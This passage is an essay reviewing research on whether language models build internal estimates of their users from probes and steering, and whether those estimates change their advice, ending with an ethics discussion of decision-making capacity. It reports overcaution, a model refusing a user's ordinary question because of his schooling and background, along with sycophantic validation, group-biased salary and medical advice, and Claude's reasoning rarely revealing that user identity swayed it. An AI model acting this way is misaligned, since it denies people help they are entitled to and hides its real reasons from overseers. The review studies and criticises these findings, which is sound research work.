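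In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to close these gaps with a causal mediation analysis of several open-weight models, which tested whether a user's attributes affect the answers through the user model. They first measured how the attributes in a conversation changed the probes' predictions. Then they steered the activations and measured how the models' answers to 120 requests changed. In all the models, steering had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. As they gradually raised the representation of socioeconomic status, the models suggested gradually more expensive items.

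Steering has a similar effect to stating the attribute, which is useful evidence because we would expect this if the direction carried the same information as the statement. But even if cues change the activations and steering the activations changes the responses, everyday cues could still have little effect on responses if they move the activations much less than steering does. Chen and colleagues are fairly careful about this. They describe the analysis as "delicate", because it depends on subtle cues among confounding variables, and say that it "suggests" a causal role. They go further when they call the user model "a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition", which assumes a good deal about what kind of state it is.

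In the follow-up, probes trained on role-played conversations also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments, with 89.5% accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only patterns specific to the programs that wrote the conversations. A wording baseline trained on the same conversations and tested on the same comments would show how much the model contributed, but the researchers' poster does not include one. Gender is also easier to infer than education, because people often mention a husband, a pregnancy or a beard but seldom mention when they left school.

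### Cues that the probe has never seen

A different team came closer to the kind of test Garg's argument requires. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) objected that because a language model had invented the simulated users in the dashboard paper, those users mostly revealed themselves through stereotypes. This made it impossible to separate the effect of a stereotype from the effect of a plain statement. In the follow-up, for example, Chen and colleagues had to drop non-binary users because, among other faults, the generated conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation.

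Neplenbroek and colleagues instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user opened either by stating an attribute, such as being 16 years old, or with a greeting that revealed nothing. The attributes were age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The user then made six more requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These mentioned something either neutral, such as liking bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as liking miso soup. The researchers tested fairly small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

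The researchers trained the probes only on the openings, including those with no information about the user. The probes learned what the activations look like after a user says that she is Asian, but nothing in their training text mentioned soup. Word counts from the same openings would be almost no help in interpreting a favourite food. If the probes respond to miso soup, the connection between the soup and the group must come from the language model.

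They did respond. The probe for Gemma classed the user as Asian 7.4% of the time after a neutral conversation and 98.8% of the time after one full of stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The probes were not completely reliable this far from their training examples, and for Gemma and Llama they tended to drift towards classing users as children even when the conversation was neutral. The difference between the two kinds of conversation is therefore a better guide than the raw percentages, and for many groups it was large.

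The models rarely stated these estimates. When users asked directly what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests were more revealing. One user, who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things but not their background, asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and the story included Korean street food and K-pop.

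Cues could outweigh what users had said about themselves. When users who had said they were white later mentioned interests stereotypical of another group, the probe for Gemma predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The probe for Llama assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. A chatbot could therefore return to an assumption that a user had corrected at the start of the conversation.

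Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the estimates by steering. Pushing the activations towards the group the user had stated worked well. Pushing them towards "no information" did not, and answers to indirect requests then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. When the researchers steered too strongly, the answers broke down until they consisted only of the group's name. This suggests that steering partly works by making certain words more likely, as might be expected, since these probes, like the ones in the dashboard paper, use activations recorded just as the model is about to complete the sentence "I think the race of this user is".

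This study is better evidence for step 2 than the accuracies in the dashboard paper because it shows that models connect what users say with groups the users never mention. But the models might connect miso soup with Asia without connecting the user with Asia. The study can't rule this out because the conversations were always about the user, never about somebody else's favourite soup. It also did not test education.

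### Telling the user apart from other people

Viégas and Wattenberg compared the user with somebody else by putting car brands, from Kia to Rolls-Royce, into the sentences "I have a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car". If the probe for socioeconomic status responds only to words, a more expensive brand should raise its estimate in both sentences. If it reflects the model's estimate of the user, the brand should matter much less when the car belongs to George's friend. They took the results as support for the view that the language model has a model of the user.

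This is a good control because the words next to the brand are the same in both sentences. A classifier that adds up words and pairs of words can't make the effect of the brand depend on who owns the car, so it would give a Rolls-Royce about the same advantage over a Kia in each. Viégas and Wattenberg also tried an intermediate case, "My dad has a … car". A father's Rolls-Royce is evidence about the user's background, so a good estimate of the user should respond to it more than to a stranger's car.

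*Slot Machines* supports the idea that models keep track of who has which trait. In Qwen3-32B, the directions for the current character's traits were almost unrelated to those for the previous character's, so the model was not simply mixing the traits together. But Bogdan and Lindsey got the same results when the user and the assistant described themselves as when they described made-up characters. If other models work the same way, "user model" is a slightly misleading name, because a model would represent Alexei with the same mechanism it uses for anyone in a text, and only his place in the conversation would make him the user.

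Other results suggest that probes sometimes do respond to the words. *What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, retrained probes like those in the dashboard paper on a small Llama model and tested them on single messages. A neutral question gave a probability of 0.94 that the user was male. "As a mum of three" lowered this to 0.50, but "My husband and I" raised it to 0.97, although most people who write this are women. The probe may have responded to "husband" as a masculine word. However, this increase is small and comes from one phrase, and the post also reports a separate check in which the gender and education probes mostly tracked the user.

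The post also contains some of the few results on how wording affects the estimate of education. The writer made 520 pairs of messages, with the two messages in each pair differing in one feature. More complex grammar raised the estimate in about 17% of cases. Typing errors lowered it in 8%, and writing in lowercase or without punctuation lowered it in 7%. Probes for three larger models showed much the same pattern. These effects are in the direction we would expect if a chatbot took Alexei's halting English as a sign of little schooling.

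We would also expect this result from a probe that had only learned to recognise complicated sentences. These probes learned about education from users simulated by GPT-3.5, which may well have written longer sentences for graduates than for school leavers. Because grammar is both a feature of the text and evidence about the writer, changing a message's grammar cannot show whether the probe is tracking the text or the writer. The case that models represent users is therefore fairly good for gender, race and socioeconomic status, and weaker for education.

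The comparison with George's friend could be adapted to education. A teacher could write to a chatbot in polished English, paste in a letter from Alexei and ask for help answering it. If the model's estimate of the user's education falls as far as it does when Alexei writes to the chatbot himself, the model is representing the text. If the estimate stays where the teacher's own writing put it, the model's representation separates the teacher from Alexei.

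## What models infer from real conversations and how far it changes their answers

Most of the evidence for a user model comes from conversations that a language model wrote or that researchers assembled from templates. Step 3 of the argument requires that, in ordinary use, a model forms an estimate of someone like Alexei from whatever he happens to type, and that this estimate changes the answer he gets. Two teams looked for this in real conversations in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Holmov and colleagues concluded that models have estimates of their users that researchers can read and rewrite. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, concluded that models have difficulty inferring who their users are, and that a user's social group makes very little difference to the advice.

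### Asking a model about its user

Holmov and colleagues call their method Belief Self-Distillation. They used about 27,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and 31,000 prompts designed to get past models' safety training. After each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions covered 13 attributes, including education level (school or university) and complexity of reasoning (simple, moderate or sophisticated). The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option. They call these averages the model's beliefs.

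They then compressed the information behind these answers. One copy of the model reads the conversation, and a matrix *A* turns its 4,096 activations at the end of the text, *h₁*, into a "user vector" of 128 numbers. Another copy receives only a question about the user, and a matrix *B* adds the vector to that copy's activations, *h₂*:

*v = A·h₁*

*h₂′ = h₂ + B·v*

Training adjusts *A* and *B*, and leaves the model itself alone, until the second copy answers as the model did with the conversation in front of it. For each question, the mismatch is

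*D = Σ p·log(p / q)*

where *p* is the probability of an option given the conversation and *q* is its probability given only the vector. Suppose the model gave "university" 0.9 and "school" 0.1 after reading a conversation, and the second copy gave each 0.5. Then *D* is about 0.37, and it falls to zero as the two sets of probabilities come together. The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything it gets right about a particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

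To change an estimate, the researchers took the average vector for one answer, such as "female", subtracted the average for another, such as "male", and added the difference through *B*. They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the same kind of difference, computed from the full activations, and with a random direction. The table shows how often each method flipped the model's answer about the user.

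| Model | Steering with the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector clearly gives better control, especially in Llama. But these percentages count changes in the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, not changes in the help it gives. The researchers had trained *A* and *B* on those same questions, so we would expect their method to have an advantage. For open-ended replies they give only examples, such as a different film recommendation or a story with a different main character. They did measure refusal, which depends partly on the intent the model infers.

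Steering was also imprecise. In Llama, changing one attribute flipped the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average, more often than ordinary steering flipped its target attribute. If a researcher raised a user's apparent education and the advice improved, the cause might be an accompanying change in apparent income.

The results for education reveal little about Alexei. Llama put 94% of users at university level, so its estimate might explain worse answers for the remaining 6%, but probably not for a large group of people. The models' estimates of how complex a user's reasoning is come closer to a view of ability. Steering flipped Llama's estimate every time, Qwen's 55% of the time and OLMo's 60%. Steering can therefore make the models label a user "simple" or "sophisticated", but the researchers did not test whether the label affects what the user is told.

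The answers were also only moderately stable. Across attributes, 72% to 78% of the differently worded versions of a question agreed with the majority answer, compared with the 69% that four coin tosses would average on the same measure. Answers about intent were much more stable, at 92% to 95%. The user vectors were mostly alike. Only about a fifth of a typical vector was specific to the user, and the rest described a default person, who in all three models was male, European, middle-income, apolitical and well-meaning.

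### Estimates that do not match the user

Neplenbroek and colleagues compared models' guesses about users with what the users had reported about themselves. They used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, who had also filled in a survey. They gave the conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and asked it to choose one option for each of seven user attributes. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for five of these attributes.

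| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Guessing at random | Always naming the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 25.0 | 73.2 |
| Age | 50.5 | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 33.3 | 59.7 |

Kimi guessed users' education no more accurately than choosing at random among the three levels, and far less accurately than always choosing the most common one. It did better at guessing whether users were native English speakers. This makes sense because users' messages show how they write English, while a conversation about immigration or pets may contain nothing about their education.

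Kimi might have encoded more about users than its answers showed, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The probes mostly did slightly better than guessing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best scored about 0.4 when choosing among all the groups and about 0.7 when choosing between two equally common ones. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to predict.

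These results are compatible with those of Holmov and colleagues, who tested whether they could recover the model's own answers about a user, which can be definite but wrong. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce were able to compare a model's estimates with the truth. They look for what they call a model's "revealed belief" by adding a request whose answer depends on the model's estimate of the user, rather than asking for that estimate directly. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan.

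For the PRISM conversations, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary, and kept only the conversations in which both implied the same gender. They had also trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in activations and answers questions about them in English. The decoder's answer matched the user's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder was better at predicting how the model would treat the user, matching the gender in the model's summaries and obituaries 73% of the time.

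The researchers could do this only for gender, and only in the smaller of their two models. Every request they tried for the other attributes biased the result, so there is no comparable result for education. For example, when they asked for a story about the user, the models nearly always made the main character a woman. A follow-up paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), describes a newer decoder that recovers user attributes and did better than direct questions across several tasks. Choi and colleagues also found that direct questions about gender worked much worse with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the small one. That is a reason for some caution about Kimi's poor guesses, because no one ran probes on Kimi.

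Wrong estimates could still harm people. If a model mistakes a graduate who types carelessly for someone with little schooling, and gives her a worse answer as a result, she has the same complaint as Alexei. But comparing graduates with school leavers would miss this. If the model's estimates of education are unrelated to users' real education, both groups will get worse answers about equally often, and their averages will look the same. To detect it, researchers would have to group users by the model's estimates instead of by their survey answers.

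### How much the user's group changes the advice

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) reported in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that users' identities had large effects on models' answers. They placed each PRISM conversation before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The questions were the same for everyone, and a doctor had checked that the right medical advice did not depend on the patient's background. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to reply with yes, no or a salary.

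For some kinds of question, the models responded differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. They recommended lower salaries to non-white applicants and gave older users more conservative answers. The only information the models had about a user was an earlier conversation on another subject, and the user did not have to state their race, gender or age in it.

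Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated this experiment with three other models and a second collection of conversations, and measured the size of the differences. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most different groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. For the other kinds of question, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two and a half questions out of 50. Education was one of the two attributes that had the least effect.

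The two studies measured different things. Kearney and colleagues counted a question if the difference between groups was statistically significant, and with thousands of conversations even a tiny difference can be significant. They also measured the probability of "yes", whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer the model gave. If the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.60, "yes" is still the likelier answer. Kearney and colleagues had also chosen the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect. A rise from 0.55 to 0.60 can still matter, since chatbots often pick their words partly at random and five more users in a hundred would get a "yes". But the result is much weaker evidence of differing advice than "more than half of the questions" suggests.

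Individual conversations mattered far more than groups. The same model's salary recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 depending on the preceding conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to predict these differences from users' attributes and from features of the text, such as emotion, politeness, readability and topic. Topic was generally the best predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after a conversation about luxury travel and lower ones after a conversation about budget travel or looking for a job. Other connections are harder to explain. Users were more likely to be told to see a doctor after discussing pets. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma gave more favourable legal advice, while Qwen gave less favourable advice.

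The researchers also compared pairs of PRISM users. When two people had discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations for them differed by $1,494 on average if they belonged to the same group and by $1,508 if they did not. When they had discussed different topics, the figures were $1,678 and $1,681. Belonging to different groups added at most $14 to the difference, and discussing different topics added more than $170. Most of the difference remains even when both group and topic are the same, so topic, at least as divided into PRISM's 22 broad categories, does not explain most of it.

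A model can answer groups of users differently because they discuss different topics, even if it makes no estimate of the user. Younger people in PRISM talked more about looking for work, and conversations about looking for work led to lower salary recommendations. People whose education ended at secondary school talked more about animals, while more highly educated people talked more about travel. A model could therefore treat less educated users differently because the earlier topic was still influencing its answers. When the researchers included topic in their predictions, the influence of users' attributes shrank by about 14%, so topic accounts for some of the group differences but apparently not most.

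They also told the models to make sure their advice was not biased towards any group. This removed nearly all the significant differences on political questions but didn't change the number on salaries or benefits. We might expect this lack of change if the models were reacting to the topic of the earlier conversation, since a warning about groups would then have little effect.

Neither experiment directly tested the kind of treatment Alexei received. The models could answer only with a word or a number, so they could not explain less, sound patronising or decline to guess. The questions were also unrelated to the conversations before them. Data-labelling companies recruited the people in both collections, who may not have written as they would at home.

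### Why stated facts matter more than hints

The biography experiment found much larger differences than these, at least for Claude 3 Opus, but the model was told outright where users came from and how little schooling they had. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters how a model learns about a user. It conveyed a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways. Four of them stated the trait or gave a typical name, either in the user's message or in the developer's instructions to the model. The other two included an earlier conversation, written either by a person or by a language model. The study put 1,666 questions and requests to seven models and collected more than ten million responses.

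Across the 24 combinations of eight tasks and three attributes, a fact stated in the user's message made answers differ significantly between groups in 20 cases, a real conversation in nine, and a name in the developer's instructions in one. Stated facts could have large effects. Models advised older users to ask for up to $5,000 more in salary and were over ten percentage points more likely to tell them to see a doctor, but only when the prompt gave their age.

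Which group benefited also depended on the cue. Real conversations made a difference in nine cases, and another cue produced the same differences between groups in only two of them. On two of the tasks, stating that a user was Black or white had the opposite effect to including a conversation by a Black or white person. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the estimated gap between groups could change in both size and direction with the cue. If every cue worked by changing a single internal estimate of the user's ethnicity, the cues should at least shift the answers in the same direction.

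The nine significant results for real conversations may partly reflect what the conversations were about. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations for each kind of user and did not control their topics, so one long discussion of job hunting could influence the results for a whole group. Their comparison of cues is more convincing for stated facts and names, because those prompts were otherwise much the same.

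Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a stated fact as a request to take it into account. This is reasonable, since someone who says "I'm 70" before asking about chest pain presumably wants an answer for a 70-year-old. But it causes problems when the fact is irrelevant, as Alexei's schooling is to the colour of Greek statues.

Models also seem to represent stated facts about a user differently from what they infer in natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts that began with a statement such as "I don't have much money" and continued with an unrelated task. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on new prompts of the same kind. On natural conversations, where they had to predict the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43, with chance at 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better, scoring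 0.58 to 0.72 on the prompts with stated facts.

This weakens the case that the probes in the previous section had found the estimates that models use in everyday chats. Holmov and colleagues modelled their probes on the ones in *Reading Between the Prompts*. Those earlier probes responded to hints such as miso soup, but in conversations full of such hints, and few people write like that. But the drop in the newer test is not purely about hints. The natural conversations also differ in length and subject from the short artificial prompts, and those differences alone can make a probe fail.

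We should therefore be careful about applying the biography experiment to ordinary chats. If Alexei typed his question in halting English, a model would probably infer that he was not a native speaker, as Kimi often did, but it would be much less likely to infer that he had little schooling. Claude 3 Opus refused more often only when the biography showed both, so without the biography it might have answered him. Or it might have mistaken his poor English for poor schooling, but nobody has tested how often models make that mistake with real people. A chatbot with a memory may already have his schooling stored as a stated fact.

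### What models assume that users want

Models make assumptions about more than users' age or education, and some of these seem to affect ordinary answers. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied what models assume users want. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them. The researchers gave models real requests for personal advice, such as posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, and told the models to describe the writer's likely state of mind. The most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation". For ordinary WildChat conversations, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

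They also had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions about the user, such as that the user wanted emotional support or that the user wanted information. Then they trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, and used the probes to steer those models' replies. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted support made the replies more validating, while steering towards wanting information made them less validating. Unexpectedly, steering towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the models hedge more.

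The models' assumptions were often wrong. When people read posts asking for a verdict on the writer's behaviour, they judged that the writer mainly wanted comfort or reassurance in 68% of cases. When they imagined asking an AI system the same question, they expected to want this in only 54%. The models' assumptions were closer to what people want from each other, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to training on conversations between humans.

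This is better evidence for step 3 than anything the researchers found about education. The messages were real, they did not state the attribute, and changing the activations linked to the assumption changed the reply. But the steered directions might represent a feature of the language, such as emotional wording, that usually accompanies a wish for support. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the assumptions are beliefs. Steering also had only weak and inconsistent effects on answers to factual questions, where targeted underperformance appears. And a model could assume that someone wants reassurance without assuming that they couldn't cope with the facts.

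### Commercial models and users they recognise

Almost all of these experiments used small or medium-sized open-weight models. One experimenter informally tested more recent commercial models (GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5) and posted the results on an online forum. One imaginary user chatted about Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Each then asked the same question about what salary to expect. Gemini suggested about $147,500 to one and $145,000 to the other, a difference of about 2%. Afterwards, it estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, roughly a tenfold difference. Claude showed the same pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure.

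Answers to questions of taste changed more. The models recommended more romances when a request for a book had emojis and exclamation marks, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When asked, they said the writer of the emoji version was probably a woman. The experimenter suspects that post-training has left the stereotypes in place but taught the models not to use them where that would look like discrimination. There were few trials, and emojis might suggest a light-hearted book whoever sends them. The models also estimated income after giving the advice, so they may have worked it out only when asked. But the results fit a model that forms an estimate, or could easily form one, without letting it affect important advice.

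Commercial models do not treat everyone alike, though. In another Transluce study, *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model recognises a particular person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's account email address in the text the model receives. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 real or invented identities, including 70 well-known people in AI and 70 members of the general public, and supplied a name, email address and occupation for each.

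On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would do in a dilemma, and it gave other answers slightly lower marks. The differences were much larger for some individuals. When requests could be innocent or harmful, Claude was 7.3 points less suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, than of an ordinary user. It was 14 points more suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist, and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Claude refused well-known AI people outright about as often as it refused the public.

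Here frontier models gave different help to different people who made the same request, which is close to what step 3 requires. But Claude was given a name and an occupation and did not have to infer them from anyone's writing. The researchers got a similar, though not identical, pattern from an email address alone. Claude's associations with Askell or Bender are also more specific than an estimate of education, and they seem to affect its suspicion of them more than its view of what they could understand.

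Zhong and colleagues found that Claude mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or under 1%. Claude's confidence also fell when they described an unknown user as someone who tests Claude for misbehaviour, but it then mentioned the user or being tested far more often. Turning off Claude's reasoning greatly weakened the effect of the job description but left most of the effect of a famous name. A developer who checks a model's reasoning might therefore notice that the model is responding to a stated occupation, but miss that it is responding to who the user is.

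## The difference between estimating knowledge and judging competence

A model might form an estimate of Alexei that changes its answers, but step 4 of the argument also requires that estimate to be about his competence. Saying that a model takes him for "uneducated" doesn't specify what it has estimated. The table lists five things the estimate could be about and gives the closest measurement of each.

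| Content | In Alexei's case | Closest measurement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Group fact | He left school early | Probes, direct questions and the biography experiment |
| Knowledge estimate | He does not know this part of biology | Ratings of users' expertise on a subject |
| Ability estimate | He would struggle to follow an explanation | Models' labels for the complexity of a user's reasoning |
| Unfitness verdict | He should not have the answer | Refusals, which can have other causes |
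| Ranking | He counts for less than other users | The tone of replies |

Anyone can hold one of these without the others, though people often confuse them. A lawyer may know that her client, an engineer, has never read a will, and still expect him to understand one within the hour. Surgeons are advised on ethical grounds not to operate on their own children, however skilled they are, so a person can be unfit for a decision without being any less able. An aristocrat in a novel may admit that his steward is cleverer than he is and still consider him inferior, because a ranking is about respect and superiority and need not involve competence. Step 4 is true only if the model has either a low ability estimate or an unfitness verdict.

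The biography experiment varied only group facts (the user's schooling, command of English and country). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that some refusals reflected an estimate of the user's knowledge, and that Claude "simply hesitates to give information" to people who are unlikely to know the subject. Alexei's biography can't confirm this, because "not much school there" could lower estimates of both his knowledge and his ability. A test could separate the two by comparing a retired judge who has never studied chemistry with a school leaver who has worked in a chemical plant for twenty years. If a model answered the judge's chemistry questions more accurately, it would be responding to something other than knowledge of chemistry. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

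Holmov and colleagues computed directions for four user attributes: benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational manner. None of these covers what a user knows about a subject, whether the user should have an answer, or how the user ranks against other people. The directions were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, which suggests that a model may not represent such attributes separately. In Llama, steering from adversarial towards benign intent cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. If a model represents a sceptical or brusque user in much the same way as a malicious one, it might also confuse "knows little" with "should not be told", though the researchers did not test this.

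### Systems that estimate expertise on purpose

Knowledge estimates are easier to study, because some researchers want chatbots to make them. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's knowledge of the subject from the user's messages, on five levels from novice to expert. It also rated, from Copilot's replies alone, the level of knowledge they seemed to assume. By these ratings, the replies assumed too much knowledge in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.2%.

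Underestimation was associated with lower satisfaction, but only on complex tasks, and it explained about 3% of the variation. Satisfaction was also a language model's estimate, and the study can't establish causation. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that chatbots routinely assume users know little. It is weaker evidence about Alexei, because an average over all users could hide worse treatment of a small group.

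A newer system, *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), tries to estimate a person's expertise separately for each question. Forty participants, most of them university students, worked on tasks in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot's help. They rated their own expertise on each question they typed, 1,270 in total, again on five levels. ExPerT gives a language model the text of a question, along with ten other questions from the same person and that person's ratings of them. The model also receives a summary of how the person typed the question, including the typing speed, the gaps between keystrokes and the number of deletions.

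The system's estimates differed from people's own ratings by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. But the earlier method is a weak baseline. Participants rated themselves novices on about half of the questions, so always guessing "novice" would have been more accurate than the earlier method, with an average error of about 0.95. Without the typing data, the system's error was 0.49, so most of its accuracy came from the text and the person's other ratings.

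Typing data did help with some misleading questions. One computer science expert wrote "Tell me everything that you know about" two methods of scheduling a computer's tasks. From the text alone, the model classified the writer as a novice, because asking for everything sounds like a beginner's request. It corrected this when it also had the typing data, which showed that the writer had typed the technical terms quickly and steadily. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also slow typing. Writing in a second language presumably can too, so a system like this might mistake Alexei's slow typing in English for ignorance of the subject.

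People seem to like answers that suit their level. In a follow-up with 16 of the participants, average satisfaction was 3.59 out of 5 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers based on the system's estimate and 4.01 for answers based on the person's own rating. Self-described novices also preferred the adapted answers, so a chatbot can apparently treat people as beginners without offending them, at least when they would describe themselves that way. Participants' self-ratings also rose and fell within a session as they learned something or met an unfamiliar idea, so a fixed estimate of their knowledge would soon be wrong.

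A single question usually reveals too little for a good estimate. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o the same exam questions five times each and asked how expert the person asking was. It could choose one of five levels or "unknown". They measured the agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa:

*κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)*

where *P* is how often two runs agree and *Pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For a difficult set of questions from many subjects, it was 0.41, and for school science questions it was 0.31. GPT-4o answered "unknown" for 28% of the first set and 83% of the second. With "unknown" so common, two runs on the science questions must have agreed about four times in five, but mostly in declining to guess.

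"Unknown" was a sensible answer, since the questions came from test collections, not real users. But when a model does name a level, it may name a different one next time. Two people who type the same question could then, by chance, get one answer meant for a novice and another meant for an expert.

Cao and Huang's chatbot first asks the user questions, 1.2 on average. With human participants, it identified the right level of expertise 56% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The best earlier method managed at most 20%, no better than guessing among five levels. The participants were playing an assigned level from a list of what they were supposed to know, so real users' levels may be harder to identify. Still, the improvement is large, and it comes from evidence about the particular person and subject.

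### What it takes to find someone unfit to decide

None of these systems decides whether a person should have an answer. Medical ethics has a well-developed standard for that kind of decision, called decision-making capacity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland list four abilities that nearly all theorists require: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. In one of their examples, surgeons want to amputate an elderly woman's gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they have told her, but she talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. The evidence that she may lack the capacity to refuse the operation is what she says about this decision after the surgeons have explained it.

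Capacity is always relative to a particular decision at a particular time. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock write that "competence is competence for some task ...". So doctors no longer accept a general test of mental functioning, such as counting back from 100 in sevens, as proof that a patient can or cannot choose a treatment. Even an accurate estimate of someone's general ability is therefore not enough to establish whether they are fit to make a given decision. A ruling on capacity also has to be yes or no, because it determines who makes the decision, while an estimate can be a matter of degree.

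In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes similar principles law. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. An unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that they can't. Incapacity must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and it cannot be established merely from a person's age or appearance, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. Understanding an explanation in simple language counts as understanding.

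If the village refusal were a judgment that Alexei was unfit, it would fall far short of this standard. His biography mentions no impairment, and Claude gave his background as its reason for refusing, without trying a simpler explanation. The Act concerns decisions that other people might take over, whereas a chatbot that won't answer an exam question leaves Alexei free to make his own decisions. But the comparison still shows a basic fault in the refusal, because withholding an answer from a person can't show whether he would understand it.

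Some ethicists think that the required level of competence rises with the risk. On this view, a patient can be competent to accept a life-saving treatment but not to refuse it, since refusing by mistake would be so much worse. Other ethicists reply that a person's ability does not change with the stakes. If the first group is right, a chatbot has reason to take extra care with drug doses, for example, but not to withhold the usual day of ovulation, where not knowing is probably riskier than knowing. Hawkins and Charland also treat both wrongly affirming and wrongly denying someone's capacity as moral failures, because wrongly denying it takes away a capable person's power to direct their own life.

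### A tutor, a pharmacist and a wrong answer

A tutor whose pupil has never studied fractions explains them by cutting up a cake, avoids the word "denominator", and then asks the pupil to try an example. She has estimated that the pupil knows little about fractions, and perhaps estimated the pupil's ability too. But she uses these estimates to decide how to teach the same mathematics, and she uses the example to check them. If the pupil solves it at once, she moves on. A chatbot can do much the same by giving a plain explanation and asking whether it was too simple.

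A chatbot can give a plain answer without estimating anything about the user, though. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had models continue conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. The models adapted to the previous speaker's style, often more closely than the original human reply had. In 62.5% of comparisons, they matched the length of the previous speaker's message significantly better than people did. Models trained to follow instructions generally adapted less than models that had only been pre-trained. If Alexei writes in short, simple sentences and gets short, simple sentences back, the model may just be continuing in his style.

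The pharmacist's case involves withholding. A customer with slurred speech asks her how many sleeping tablets he can take on top of what he has been drinking. She declines to give a number, tells him why and offers to call a doctor. She has good reasons to judge him unfit to act on the information tonight, because her evidence concerns him and this decision, and the danger is serious. Because she refuses openly, he knows he still lacks an answer and can object or ask someone else. If she had refused a sober customer because of his accent, she would have reached the same verdict on worthless evidence. The village refusal resembles this second version, although it was at least open.

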